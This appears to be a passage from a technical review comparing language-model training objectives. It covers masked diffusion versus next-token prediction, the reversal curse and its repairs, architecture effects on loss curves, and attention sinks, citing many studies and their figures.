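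Differences in design could explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues drew a new masking rate for each sequence, and found that training with the widest range of rates started badly but improved most in the long run. Prabhudesai's team stopped training its masked next-token models after 50 passes, which may have been too early to see this. Ni's models had one unique token per parameter and Gao's had five, so Ni's were more prone to memorising.

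The most informative test came in June 2026, in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Xu, Wu and colleagues noticed that the earlier comparisons had used a weight decay of 0.1 for both objectives, which is far too low for next-token models on repeated text. They reproduced the original finding with models of 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, where the diffusion model reached 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. When they tuned weight decay for the next-token model and used the same value for diffusion, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the next-token model 3.42. The two were also close at 140 and 664 million parameters.

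Xu and colleagues found that hiding tokens still helped a little when models already had strong weight decay. They added a second next-token loss, calculated on a partly hidden copy of the text. The loss fell for every model size and random seed, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that getting the same improvement without the second loss would take about 1.3 times as much unique text, though the second loss adds computation to each training step.

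The placeholder doesn't seem to be essential. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested changes to the training of a next-token model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Without these changes, the model's lowest loss was 4.015. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with a placeholder lowered this to 3.910, but replacing 15% with random words lowered it to 3.841. A combination of random words, some right-to-left training and some prediction of tokens further ahead reached 3.805. These runs used a weight decay of only 0.033, so the gains would probably be smaller in a model trained with strong weight decay.

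Most of diffusion's original advantage in these small experiments therefore seems to have come from training the next-token models with too little regularization. That explanation is less certain at larger scale. Ni's team also trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code for about 150 passes, and the diffusion model overtook the next-token model on coding tests. Those runs also used a weight decay of 0.1, and nobody has published a comparison with a tuned value.

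### Objective, augmentation or regulariser

Token dropout can be described in at least three ways. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose method hides only the tokens that a model already predicts easily, calls it regularisation that works on the data and leaves the training paradigm unchanged. *Demystifying* treats it as data augmentation, the making of altered copies of training examples. It could also count as a new objective, because the model now minimises its loss at predicting "leaves" from "The ___" as well as from "The ferry".

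All three descriptions are accurate. The quantity that training minimises has changed, so on a strict definition the objective has too. But a developer could get the same effect by storing the altered copies with their original targets and leaving the loss function unchanged. Weighted losses are ambiguous in the same way, but hiding tokens also creates contexts that the corpus never contained. "Regulariser" describes the effect, which is less overfitting, rather than the method. The strict definition is also too broad to be useful. Weight decay can be written as an extra term in the loss, so strengthening it would count as changing the objective, but few people would say that it replaces next-token prediction.

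A workable convention is to count a change to the input as part of the data, provided the model still predicts the next token at every position. Hidden inputs then count as data, and in Gao's results they account for 1.15 of the 1.25 percentage points between next-token prediction and diffusion. The remaining 0.10 comes from the changed target and the changed attention together, and is too small to mean much.

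When deciding what to credit for an effect, it matters more whether another ingredient can produce the same effect. Stronger weight decay removed most of the gap without hiding any tokens. The resistance to overfitting that people credited to the masked objective can therefore come from several sources, and a next-token model can have it too.

### What to hold equal

Models trained on the same data with different objectives can't be matched in every respect, so researchers have to choose which quantity to match. Training steps are the easiest to match but the least informative. In Vicentino's comparison, each model processed about 328 million tokens, but the loss was computed on nearly all of them for the next-token model and on about half for the diffusion model.

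Matching the number of computing operations is fairer when the question is how much computation each objective needs. An earlier study had found that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same loss on fresh text. Wang, He and colleagues re-estimated that figure with about 1,700 models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026). They got 17.8 when they scored diffusion in the usual way, which averages over random orders and gives only an upper bound on the model's true loss. The multiple fell to 12.8 when they scored the same trained models in the order the software would use to generate text, choosing the most confident position each time.

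Their fitted curves put the second score about 2% below the first at the largest budget. If the same correction applied to Xu's diffusion model, its loss would fall from 3.48 to about 3.41, about the same as the tuned next-token model's 3.42. This estimate is rough because Wang's models didn't train on repeated text.

The results so far look contradictory until they are sorted by what each team held equal:

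| Held equal | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data and steps | Vicentino | The next-token model overfits after step 14,000; diffusion is still improving at 20,000 |
| Computing operations, with fresh text | Wang and colleagues | Next-token prediction is ahead, with a loss of about 2.4 against 2.8 |
| Loss, with fresh text | Wang and colleagues | Diffusion needs 12.8 times as many operations |
| Unique text, with the usual weight decay | Prabhudesai and colleagues | Diffusion is ahead, 3.55 against 3.71 |
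| Unique text, with tuned weight decay | Xu and colleagues | About level, 3.48 against 3.42 |

Each of these results supports a different claim, and none is wrong. The second and third rows are relevant to a company with plenty of text and a limited budget, and the last two to one with plenty of computing power and little text. Someone who wants to know whether an objective causes a particular behaviour should usually compare models with equal loss. Otherwise the behaviour may appear only because one model predicts text better. Models with equal loss can still differ in other ways, as Liu's experiments showed.

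Using the same settings for both objectives can also favour one of them. Ni's and Prabhudesai's teams both note that their shared settings came from years of tuning next-token models. Wang and colleagues found that using the standard architecture for both objectives makes diffusion look worse than it has to. They tested block diffusion, which writes short blocks from left to right and fills in the tokens within each block in any order. With blocks of 32 tokens, it needed 9.6 times as much computation as next-token prediction when it used an ordinary network, and 7.8 times as much when the network was split into one part for the finished text and another for the hidden tokens.

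Smaller blocks narrowed the gap further, to 3.0 with four tokens and the split network. A block of one token would allow only left-to-right order, so changing the block size moves training between the two objectives. Anyone claiming that a behaviour disappears "under a masked objective" should therefore specify which masked objective they mean. These figures come from single runs using up to 10²⁰ operations, far fewer than leading models use.

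### Paired models and mixed objectives

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) presents Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders built for comparison, which researchers can use to test particular behaviours. The pairs come in several sizes and share the same data, architecture and training recipe. Each encoder learned by filling in hidden words with attention in both directions, and each decoder learned by next-token prediction with causal attention. This design removes most of the usual differences between the two, but objective and attention still change together.

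Ettin also includes models that switched objective partway through training, and the first objective still affected their performance. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion parameters that had been trained further on the masked objective. On generation tasks, the advantage was reversed. Explaining a model's performance may therefore require considering the order of its objectives as well as the latest one. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that switching from next-token to masked training produced better encoders than masked training alone.

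A model can also train on both objectives at once. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, varying the share of each objective and the number of passes over the data. Every model processed 32 billion tokens in total. The same weights served both objectives, and only the input and the attention mask changed.

With a single pass over the data, giving 1/64 of the training to masked diffusion made little difference to next-token performance (an average score of 26.9, against 26.1 for pure next-token training). But models with a similarly small share of masked training were better at using context on both sides than models trained only on masked diffusion. This resembles Xue's finding that a little left-to-right text helps an any-order model. A network can apparently learn much of what it needs for one objective by training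 on the other.

The benefit was much larger when text was scarce. After 128 passes over 250 million tokens, the best mixture scored 19.1 and pure next-token prediction scored 9.4. That mixture used next-token prediction for only an eighth of its training, or about 16 passes, roughly the number Samuel and Charpentier recommend. But all 50 models used a weight decay of 0.1, so tuning the weight decay for next-token prediction might have closed much of this gap as well.

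## The reversal curse as a worked case

Loss curves and benchmark averages combine many abilities, which makes it hard to see what an objective contributed. A narrow failure is easier to trace. One example is the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Since 2023, researchers have repaired this failure by changing the training text, the objective or the attention pattern, and each repair suggests a different cause.

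### The 2023 result

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the failure its name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short documents about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always put the name first and others always put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest GPT-3 then answered new questions about these people:

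| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The name-first score is lower partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the researchers reversed the name-first facts, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name, so it had not even partly learned the answer. Changing the model's size, switching to Llama or adjusting the training settings made no difference. Adding a third set of facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements can be reversed, made no difference either.

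The effect was milder in a test that used facts about real celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt, so it could do the logic but had difficulty retrieving the fact from its weights.

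Those models are obsolete, but newer left-to-right models fail in the same way. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), Jeon, Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on facts that led from a parent to a child. The model scored 99% in that direction and 3% in the other.

### Why left-to-right prediction took the blame

In next-token training on the sentence "A is B", the network has to predict B from A but never A from B, because B comes later. Berglund and colleagues sketched a similar explanation: each update makes B more likely after A, and it would be sensible for the same update to make A more likely after B, but nothing in the loss encourages that. They left open whether models with other objectives have the same problem.

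Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, an open model that supports two objectives, next-token prediction and blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model fills in a hidden stretch of text using the text on either side. After next-token training on the name-first facts, both sizes of GLM scored 0% on reversed questions. After blank infilling on the same facts, the smaller model scored 88% and the larger one 74%. But blank infilling also lets the network attend to later text, so the objective and the attention pattern changed together.

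A theoretical study supported the same suspicion. According to Jeon and colleagues, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that in a simplified one-layer model, next-token training on "A is B" strengthens the link from A to B but leaves the link from B to A unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the curse persisted across different numbers of layers and vocabulary sizes, and both with relative position encoding and with no position encoding.

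### Rival repairs

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the next-token loss and changed the training text. They trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with its chunks in reverse order. Words within a chunk kept their order, so a sentence ending "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would begin "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" in the reversed copy. After ordinary fine-tuning on invented name-first facts, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0% on reversed questions. Reversing the text while keeping names intact raised this to 89.7%, and reversing it in random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised it to 99.0%.

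The size of the chunks matters because the model has to write the answer in normal order. In a test with artificial names, reversing the text word by word gave 95.8% accuracy on two-word names but only 2.0% on five-word names. The method also helped much less with real facts learned in pretraining. When given a celebrity's parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with half its text reversed named the celebrity on the first attempt 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained normally with the same amount of compute.

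These results seem to show that the data causes the reversal curse. But training left to right on reversed text is much the same as training right to left on ordinary text, which most people would call a different objective. Reversed text still counts as data under the earlier convention for hidden input tokens.

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) attributed the reversal curse to the objective, calling the curse an inherent failure of next-token prediction. When they trained models on artificial key-value pairs, the next-token model scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards, while a masked model trained at every masking rate scored 100% in both directions. They used a different architecture for each objective, but report consistent results with a single architecture.

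The advantage was smaller on harder material. On facts from Wikipedia, a small masked model got 7.9% of backward questions right, against 4.3% for a next-token model of the same size, and did slightly worse on forward questions (11% against 14%).

Another possible cause is attention that covers only earlier tokens. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reported that BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, does not show the curse. Golovneva and colleagues cite Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's finding that models like BERT do show it. Kitouni's experiment may explain part of the disagreement. A BERT-style model with a fixed masking rate scored 21% forwards and 22% backwards, so it was about equally poor in both directions. Kitouni and colleagues think that a fixed rate often leaves part of a long name visible, so the model is rarely trained to produce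 the whole name from the other entity. Bidirectional attention alone is therefore not enough to retrieve facts well in both directions.

Lv and colleagues also improved Llama's performance on reversed questions, by about 70 percentage points, but they added bidirectional attention and an infilling objective at the same time. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest instead that the curse arises because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it up with others. Their repair uses JEPA, a design that predicts internal representations, and needs neither special data nor attention to later text. JEPA also changes what the network predicts, so this repair doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either.

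The result that is hardest to reconcile with an inherent failure of next-token prediction comes from Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of question:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (six copies)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
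- The name of Bob is? Bob.

None of these identifies Bob's wife. The second is true of any married Alice, and the third is trivial. Yet the model answered about half of the questions of the form "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. This happens because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both lead to the name Bob, so the model treats them alike and transfers the answer about the wife from one to the other.

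The method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only about 10% for three-token names. It also fell from 55% to 12% when the team reduced the weight decay from 0.30 to 0.15, and a plainer version of the extra questions ("The name of Alice is? Alice") never worked. Still, the loss and attention pattern were ordinary and the training text contained no reversed facts, so next-token prediction doesn't make the curse unavoidable.

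### How masked training carries a fact over

*DiffER* (2026) notes that most explanations of the curse concern left-to-right models, so they don't show whether it is a general limit on learning relations or only a result of left-to-right training. The curse is weaker in masked diffusion models. Jeon and colleagues argue that a step is missing from the usual explanation, which is that these models learn to fill in blanks using context on both sides.

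Masking "A is B" can produce the training example "___ is B", with A as the answer. The reverse question, "B is ___", has the same clue and answer in swapped positions, and no training example has this form. The training loss therefore doesn't measure how the model answers it, as with the impossible prompts in Reizinger's artificial language. For the model to answer correctly, something in the network has to generalize from the first order to the second.

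In a one-layer transformer, Jeon and colleagues can say exactly what does this. At the blank, the network gives every candidate word a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Each visible word adds something to the score of each candidate. What B adds to the score of A is a product:

α × Y(A,B)

Y(A,B), which stores the fact, measures how strongly the presence of B supports the answer A. It depends only on the network's weights, so it is the same wherever B appears. The network retrieves the fact through the other factor, α, the share of the blank's attention that goes to B, which does depend on position.

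As an invented example, suppose there are 100 candidate names, training has raised Y(A,B) to 10, and every other contribution is zero. In "___ is B", the attention weight from the blank to B is 0.8, so A has a score of 8 and a probability of 97%. In "B is ___", the weight might fall to 0.5, giving A a score of 5 and a probability of 60%. If the weight fell to 0.1, the probability would be only 3%, even though the network had stored the fact just as strongly.

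Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A,B) and lowers the corresponding number for every wrong answer. The upward push on Y(A,B) is at least α(1 − p), where p is the probability the network currently gives to A, so it is strongest early in training. Next-token training on "A is B" instead raises Y(B,A), because A is the clue and B the answer, and leaves Y(A,B) at its starting value. If that value is zero, the probability of A in the example above is 1%, the same as chance, however much attention B receives.

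Jeon and colleagues also prove that a small training step on "___ is B", applied to the stored numbers that involve B as a clue, lowers the loss on "B is ___". The effect is proportional to the product of the attention weights in the two arrangements. With the invented figures, that product is 0.40 when the weight in the second arrangement is 0.5, and 0.08 when it is 0.1. The proof covers only the change to these stored numbers, but training also changes the attention weights.

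### Changing the position encoding

The argument requires B to pass on the same content from any position, and whether it does depends on how the network represents word order. Many older transformers, including BERT, add a position vector to each token before attention. The content that B passes on then varies with its place in the sentence, so no single Y(A,B) exists. Relative encodings affect only how strongly one position attends to another. RoPE, the most common, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on the distance between them, while ALiBi adjusts the attention score by an amount proportional to that distance.

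These encodings differ in how well they preserve the route to B when the order flips. With ALiBi, the attention scores in the two arrangements differ only by a constant, so they are perfectly correlated. With RoPE, they are positively correlated on average, under statistical assumptions that Jeon and colleagues call an idealisation. Their lower bound on that correlation is at least 0.337 for typical network sizes and distances of up to 50 tokens.

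They tested this by training one-layer masked models on sequences in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital, with zeros as filler. The models never saw the capital first. The researchers then changed only the position encoding:

| Position encoding | Forward, 10 tokens | Reverse, 10 tokens | Forward, 20 tokens | Reverse, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
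| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Models with all three encodings learned the forward order almost perfectly, and their reverse accuracy followed the ranking the theory predicts. With the same objective, data and model size, changing the architecture raised reverse accuracy from 11.5% to 99.8%. A one-layer next-token model scored 99.8% forwards and 0% in reverse. Changing the position encoding also didn't remove the curse in the 2024 experiments on left-to-right models, so the encoding seems to matter only when the objective has led the model to store something that attention can retrieve.

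Large models show a similar but less clean pattern. After fine-tuning on parent-to-child facts, two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, answered 48.3% and 50.0% of the reversed questions, while three left-to-right models scored between 0.5% and 15.9%. The two groups also differ in other aspects of pretraining, and Dream began as a left-to-right model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective. In both diffusion models, attention scores for the two arrangements were positively correlated, as the theory predicts, but the proofs cover only one layer. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the reverse of "child".

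### What the model has to predict

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of masked training lets models answer reversed questions. Their models saw the test facts only from source (A) to target (B), but saw many other facts in both directions. With BERT-style masking, the models answered 100% of reversed questions about artificial symbols, 60.2% about nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and 86.4% about Berglund's invented celebrities. Next-token models scored close to zero.

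The researchers then allowed masking of the target and the relation but never the source, and accuracy fell to 0% on all three benchmarks. Jeon's equations would predict the same result, because if A is never the answer, Y(A,B) falls slightly each time the model is trained to predict something else from B.

A second possible reason for the zero is that a network fails to output any word it never had to predict in that role. In another test, the team never hid the target, and the model couldn't produce it even in the order it had trained on. The zeros show that predicting the source is necessary for these models, but not whether the missing piece is the link from B to A or the ability to write A at all.

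Coda-Forno and colleagues also reduced the reversal curse in left-to-right models while keeping their causal attention. They placed a masked copy of each sentence before the full one, so the model was given "___ > B" and then had to predict "A > B" token by token, with B already in context when it predicted A. These models scored 99.5%, 16.7% and 45.0% on the three benchmarks, and again 0% when the masking never hid the source. For the nonsense words and celebrities, the team used a small BERT and a much larger Gemma with different pretraining, so the lower scores can't be attributed to causal attention.

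### Whether the two directions share storage

To find out how the repaired models store a fact, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity when answering "A > ___" and "B < ___". If the models used one record of the fact to answer both questions, the two patterns of activity should be closer to each other than to the patterns for unrelated facts, but they remained far apart.

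The team also tested whether the models' internal patterns change in a consistent way between a fact and its reverse. They subtracted the pattern for each reversed fact from the pattern for the original, and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between separate facts. In the left-to-right models, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked models, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though they note that a linear classifier could miss a more complicated connection.

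This does not contradict Jeon's shared storage, because the two papers mean different things by sharing. Answering B from A uses Y(B,A), while answering A from B uses a different number, Y(A,B). Jeon and colleagues say the network shares Y(A,B) between "___ is B" and "B is ___", where the clue and the answer are the same and only their positions differ. Their theory therefore also has a separate entry for each direction. Masked training fills in both entries, while next-token training fills in only one. A more direct test of the theory would compare the network's activity on "___ is B" and "B is ___".

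The one-layer account does not explain two of Coda-Forno's findings. First, the masked models never answered A when given "B > ___", where A would be wrong. Y(A,B) on its own would favour A whenever B is visible, so real networks must also use the relation. Second, BERT scored 86.4% on the celebrities with absolute positions, the encoding that transferred worst in Jeon's experiment. This is probably because Coda-Forno's training data showed other facts in both directions and Jeon's showed none. If so, suitable data can make up for an unhelpful position encoding. Showing other facts in both directions did not help next-token models in Berglund's experiments.

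### Which attribution survives

Reversed text and Ma's extra questions both reduced the curse without changing the loss function, so it is too strong to say that the curse is inherent in next-token prediction. One-way attention doesn't explain the curse either, since BERT-style attention left accuracy at 22% in Kitouni's test, and Coda-Forno's left-to-right models overcame the curse without such attention.

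A narrower claim is well supported. When ordinary text gives a fact in only one order, models trained on next-token prediction answer the reverse question at or near chance, while models trained with randomly varying masking rates usually do much better. This claim is testable because it specifies the alternative objective and the range of data. The next-token failure has persisted for three years across model sizes, families and position encodings.

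The objective accounts for more of the failure than of the success. Next-token prediction on one-order text doesn't train the network to link B to A, which is enough to explain why left-to-right models fail. Jeon and colleagues attribute the success of masked diffusion models to a combination of random masking, attention in both directions and content that doesn't vary with position. When they removed the last of these, reverse accuracy in their small models dropped to as low as 11.5%. Anyone switching to a masked objective to avoid the curse therefore also has to check the position encoding. A company fine-tuning a left-to-right model on product records can more easily write some of the records with the description first.

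## Changing the architecture, tokenizer and model size

In Jeon's small masked models, changing only the position encoding raised accuracy on reversed facts from 11.5% to 99.8%, so one detail of the architecture can determine whether a model succeeds at a narrow task. On broader measures, two large studies from 2025, both of which kept next-token prediction throughout, found that even replacing the whole architecture makes little difference.

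### Plotting one loss against another

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. It measured each checkpoint's loss on ordinary text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Each checkpoint is a dot on a chart, with text loss on the horizontal axis and answer loss on the vertical axis. Both losses fall during training, so the dots trace a curve towards the bottom left.

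This loss-to-loss curve separates two things that a change in training might do. The change might bring the model down the same curve sooner. Or it might put the model on a different curve, so that the same loss on text goes with a better or worse loss on the tests. The team fitted the curves with this formula:

test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on a given dataset could reach on the text, and E₂ is the lowest they could reach on the tests. K and κ set the slope and bend of the curve. With the invented values E₁ = 2.5, E₂ = 3.5, K = 1.5 and κ = 1, a model with a text loss of 3.5 has a test loss of 5.0, and if further training lowers its text loss to 3.0, its test loss falls to 4.25.

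The team trained transformers of the Llama 3 design and models of a different design called Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead carries forward a running summary of fixed size as it reads. Both had about 420 million parameters. After about 8 billion tokens, the losses on correct test answers were as follows:

| Training data | Mamba, five tests | Llama, five tests | Mamba, MMLU only | Llama, MMLU only |
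|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (mixed sources), without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 | 4.51 | 4.46 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 5.33 |

Changing the architecture moved the five-test average by at most 0.16, while changing the data moved it by as much as 0.87. About two thirds of the 0.87 gap comes from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and educational pages presumably resemble exam questions more than other pages do. The architectures also differ more on single tests than on the average. With FineWeb-Edu, for example, the loss on a set of easy school science questions was 5.27 for Mamba and 5.73 for Llama.

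The full curves show the same pattern. Changing the data shifted them a lot, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted them slightly. Switching from Llama to Mamba or changing the tokenizer made only small differences, and changing the number of parameters made no visible difference.

Architecture still matters to a developer. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss as its predecessor with 35% fewer tokens, which saves a lot of money. Mayilvahanan's result is about how well a model with a given loss does on the tests, not how much training it takes to reach that loss.

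The team also tried only a narrow range of weight decay values, optimisers and tokenizers. Weight decay was either 0.033 or 0.1, well below the value of 0.3 that helped fine-tuning in Han's experiments. Most runs with the Adam optimiser failed to converge, and the team left them out. The tokenizers had vocabularies of about 50,000 or 128,000 tokens, but all of them built tokens by merging common sequences of bytes, and none split text into single letters or bytes.

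In the tokenizer comparison, some models released by the developers of FineWeb lay noticeably off the team's curves. Those models use weight tying, meaning they use the same table of numbers to turn each input token into a vector and to score candidates for the next token. The team's own models use a separate table for each job. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest weight tying as a possible explanation but did not test it. If they are right, this minor design choice affects the curve more than replacing attention with a state-space model does, and "architecture has little effect" is too general a summary.

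### The same order of learning in three architectures

Averages over whole tests could hide differences in how models treat individual words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for such differences during training. They trained 18 small models, six for each of three architectures: the transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). All three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer. They also studied two older families of transformers, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The study covered 1,418 saved checkpoints in total.

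The researchers recorded the probability that each instance gave to tens of thousands of words in English sentences. They then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple heuristics:

- the word's frequency in the training text
- its n-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the few words just before it (four words, in the main analysis)
- its semantic similarity to the earlier words in the sentence, measured with word vectors from a separate program

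After "The ferry leaves at", for example, "the" would do well on frequency, "noon" on n-gram probability and "harbour" on similarity.

At its peak, a weighted sum of the three explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. The peak came early in training, when the models were mostly matching word frequencies. The fit then dropped but stayed at 50% or higher, even for the largest models.

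All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to follow word frequency. They then depended less on frequency and more on longer sequences, and after that the changes slowed down. At every step from step 80 onwards, the probabilities from the transformer, Mamba and RWKV models had a correlation of at least 0.93. Larger models entered the phases earlier in one family of transformers and later in the other.

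Michaelov and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction may be the largest factor behind these phases, and perhaps the decisive one. They note that their Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million parameters and about 2 billion tokens of training.

### Why this agreement can't single out the objective

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Every model in both studies was autoregressive and learned to predict the next token, but they also all learned by gradient descent and mostly from English text. If models with different architectures agree, the architecture probably isn't responsible, but the agreement doesn't show which of these shared factors is.

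Gradient descent could plausibly explain the first phase. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, raising its probability to 1/20 lowers the loss by 7.8 nats every time it occurs, and the network can do this without using the context. A masked model could get the same reduction, because a hidden word is as likely to be "the" as a next word is. It would then probably learn pairs of neighbouring words before longer patterns, since pairs recur more often. If so, the phases come from gradient descent on cross-entropy, whichever tokens the model has to predict.

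The text also matters, because a model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequencies would have nothing to learn after the first phase. Michaelov and colleagues used two datasets, but both were large collections of mainly English text.

The missing comparison is with a masked model trained on the same sequences, with checkpoints saved during training. The matched Ettin encoders and decoders would be a good basis for it, although they differ in attention pattern as well as objective. If the masked models also followed frequency first and longer sequences later, the cause would be something broader than next-token prediction.

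Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they deliberately kept to standard loss functions, so their study has the same gap. They find it natural that different architectures reach similar solutions, because all of them minimise the same loss. But models trained on different data also minimised the same loss, and they followed different curves. The study supports the conclusion that, among ordinary next-token models, the dataset affects the curve much more than the architecture does.

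### Attention sinks

Neither study would have detected a change inside the network that did not affect its predictions. One internal pattern of this kind comes from the architecture. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which sets how much every token draws on other tokens. In most language models, many heads put most of their weight on a single uninformative token, usually the first in the text, which researchers call an attention sink.

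Sinks are easy to understand from the arithmetic of softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights. The weight on token i is

e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens)

The weights therefore always add up to one. Suppose a head attends to apostrophes, but none of the four visible tokens is one. If all four scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 1/4, and the head passes on a mixture of four irrelevant tokens. Lowering all the scores to −10 doesn't help, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. But if the head gives the first token a score of 6 and the others 0, the first token gets 99.3% of the weight. If the value copied from this token, the sink, is close to zero, the head's output is too, so the head has almost no effect.

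*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two cases from earlier work that fit this account. A head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2 is active on computer code but attends to the first token on ordinary prose.

Ran-Milo also proved that some tasks can't be done under softmax without a sink. In his task, the input is a fixed opening token followed by tokens containing random numbers, one of which is marked as a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the opening one. Everywhere else it must output zero. For a model with one attention layer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

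1. Suppose that at some position without a trigger, the head puts a substantial weight on an ordinary token.
2. The output there has to be close to zero, so whatever the head copies from that token must be close to zero.
3. The head copies the same thing from a token wherever it is used, so this token also contributes almost nothing at the trigger.
4. Take two such tokens with different numbers and place each one before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the model can't reproduce the difference.

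A model with very small errors must therefore put nearly all its attention weight on the opening token at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In one four-layer model that Ran-Milo trained, most heads had clear sinks but one head had none.

He then replaced softmax with a rule that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one. Models with this rule solved the same task with almost no weight on the opening token. Next-token prediction isn't necessary for a sink, because these experiments used no text and the loss measured the distance between the model's output and the correct vector. The theorem doesn't establish that modelling language requires heads of this kind. The evidence for that is the behaviour of real heads like the one in Gemma.

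### Sinks under other objectives and data

If softmax causes sinks, they should also appear in models trained with other objectives, and they do. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports sinks in BERT, where many heads attend to the markers that open a text or separate its parts. It also describes sinks in image models, where the tokens that draw the attention tend to be patches of plain background.

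The objective does affect where sinks form and how much the model depends on them. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) examined three masked diffusion models, LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA. All three have sinks, but in LLaDA and Dream the sinks often move or vanish as the model fills in the text. LLaDA's sinks tend to form on punctuation, spaces and end markers. In Dream, which began as a left-to-right model, sinks start near the right-hand end and shift left as the model uncovers tokens.

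Removing the sinks severely damages left-to-right models but only slightly reduces the performance of these diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing causal mask. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, which makes it the obvious place for a sink. The objective and the attention pattern changed together here too, so the difference can't be attributed to the objective alone.

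Sinks also depend on training. Su and colleagues report that they appear only after enough optimisation, and that higher learning rates and stronger weight decay make them more pronounced. Token identity matters too. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that an end-of-text marker inserted at various points in a passage became the strongest sink in an ordinary model in 88% to 95% of cases. Because of softmax, a head needs somewhere to put unwanted weight, and the mask and the available tokens help determine where it goes.

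### Designs that weaken or remove the sink

The other half of the claim is that sinks should disappear when a head has another way to do nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept softmax but added a gate, which multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token. When these numbers are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

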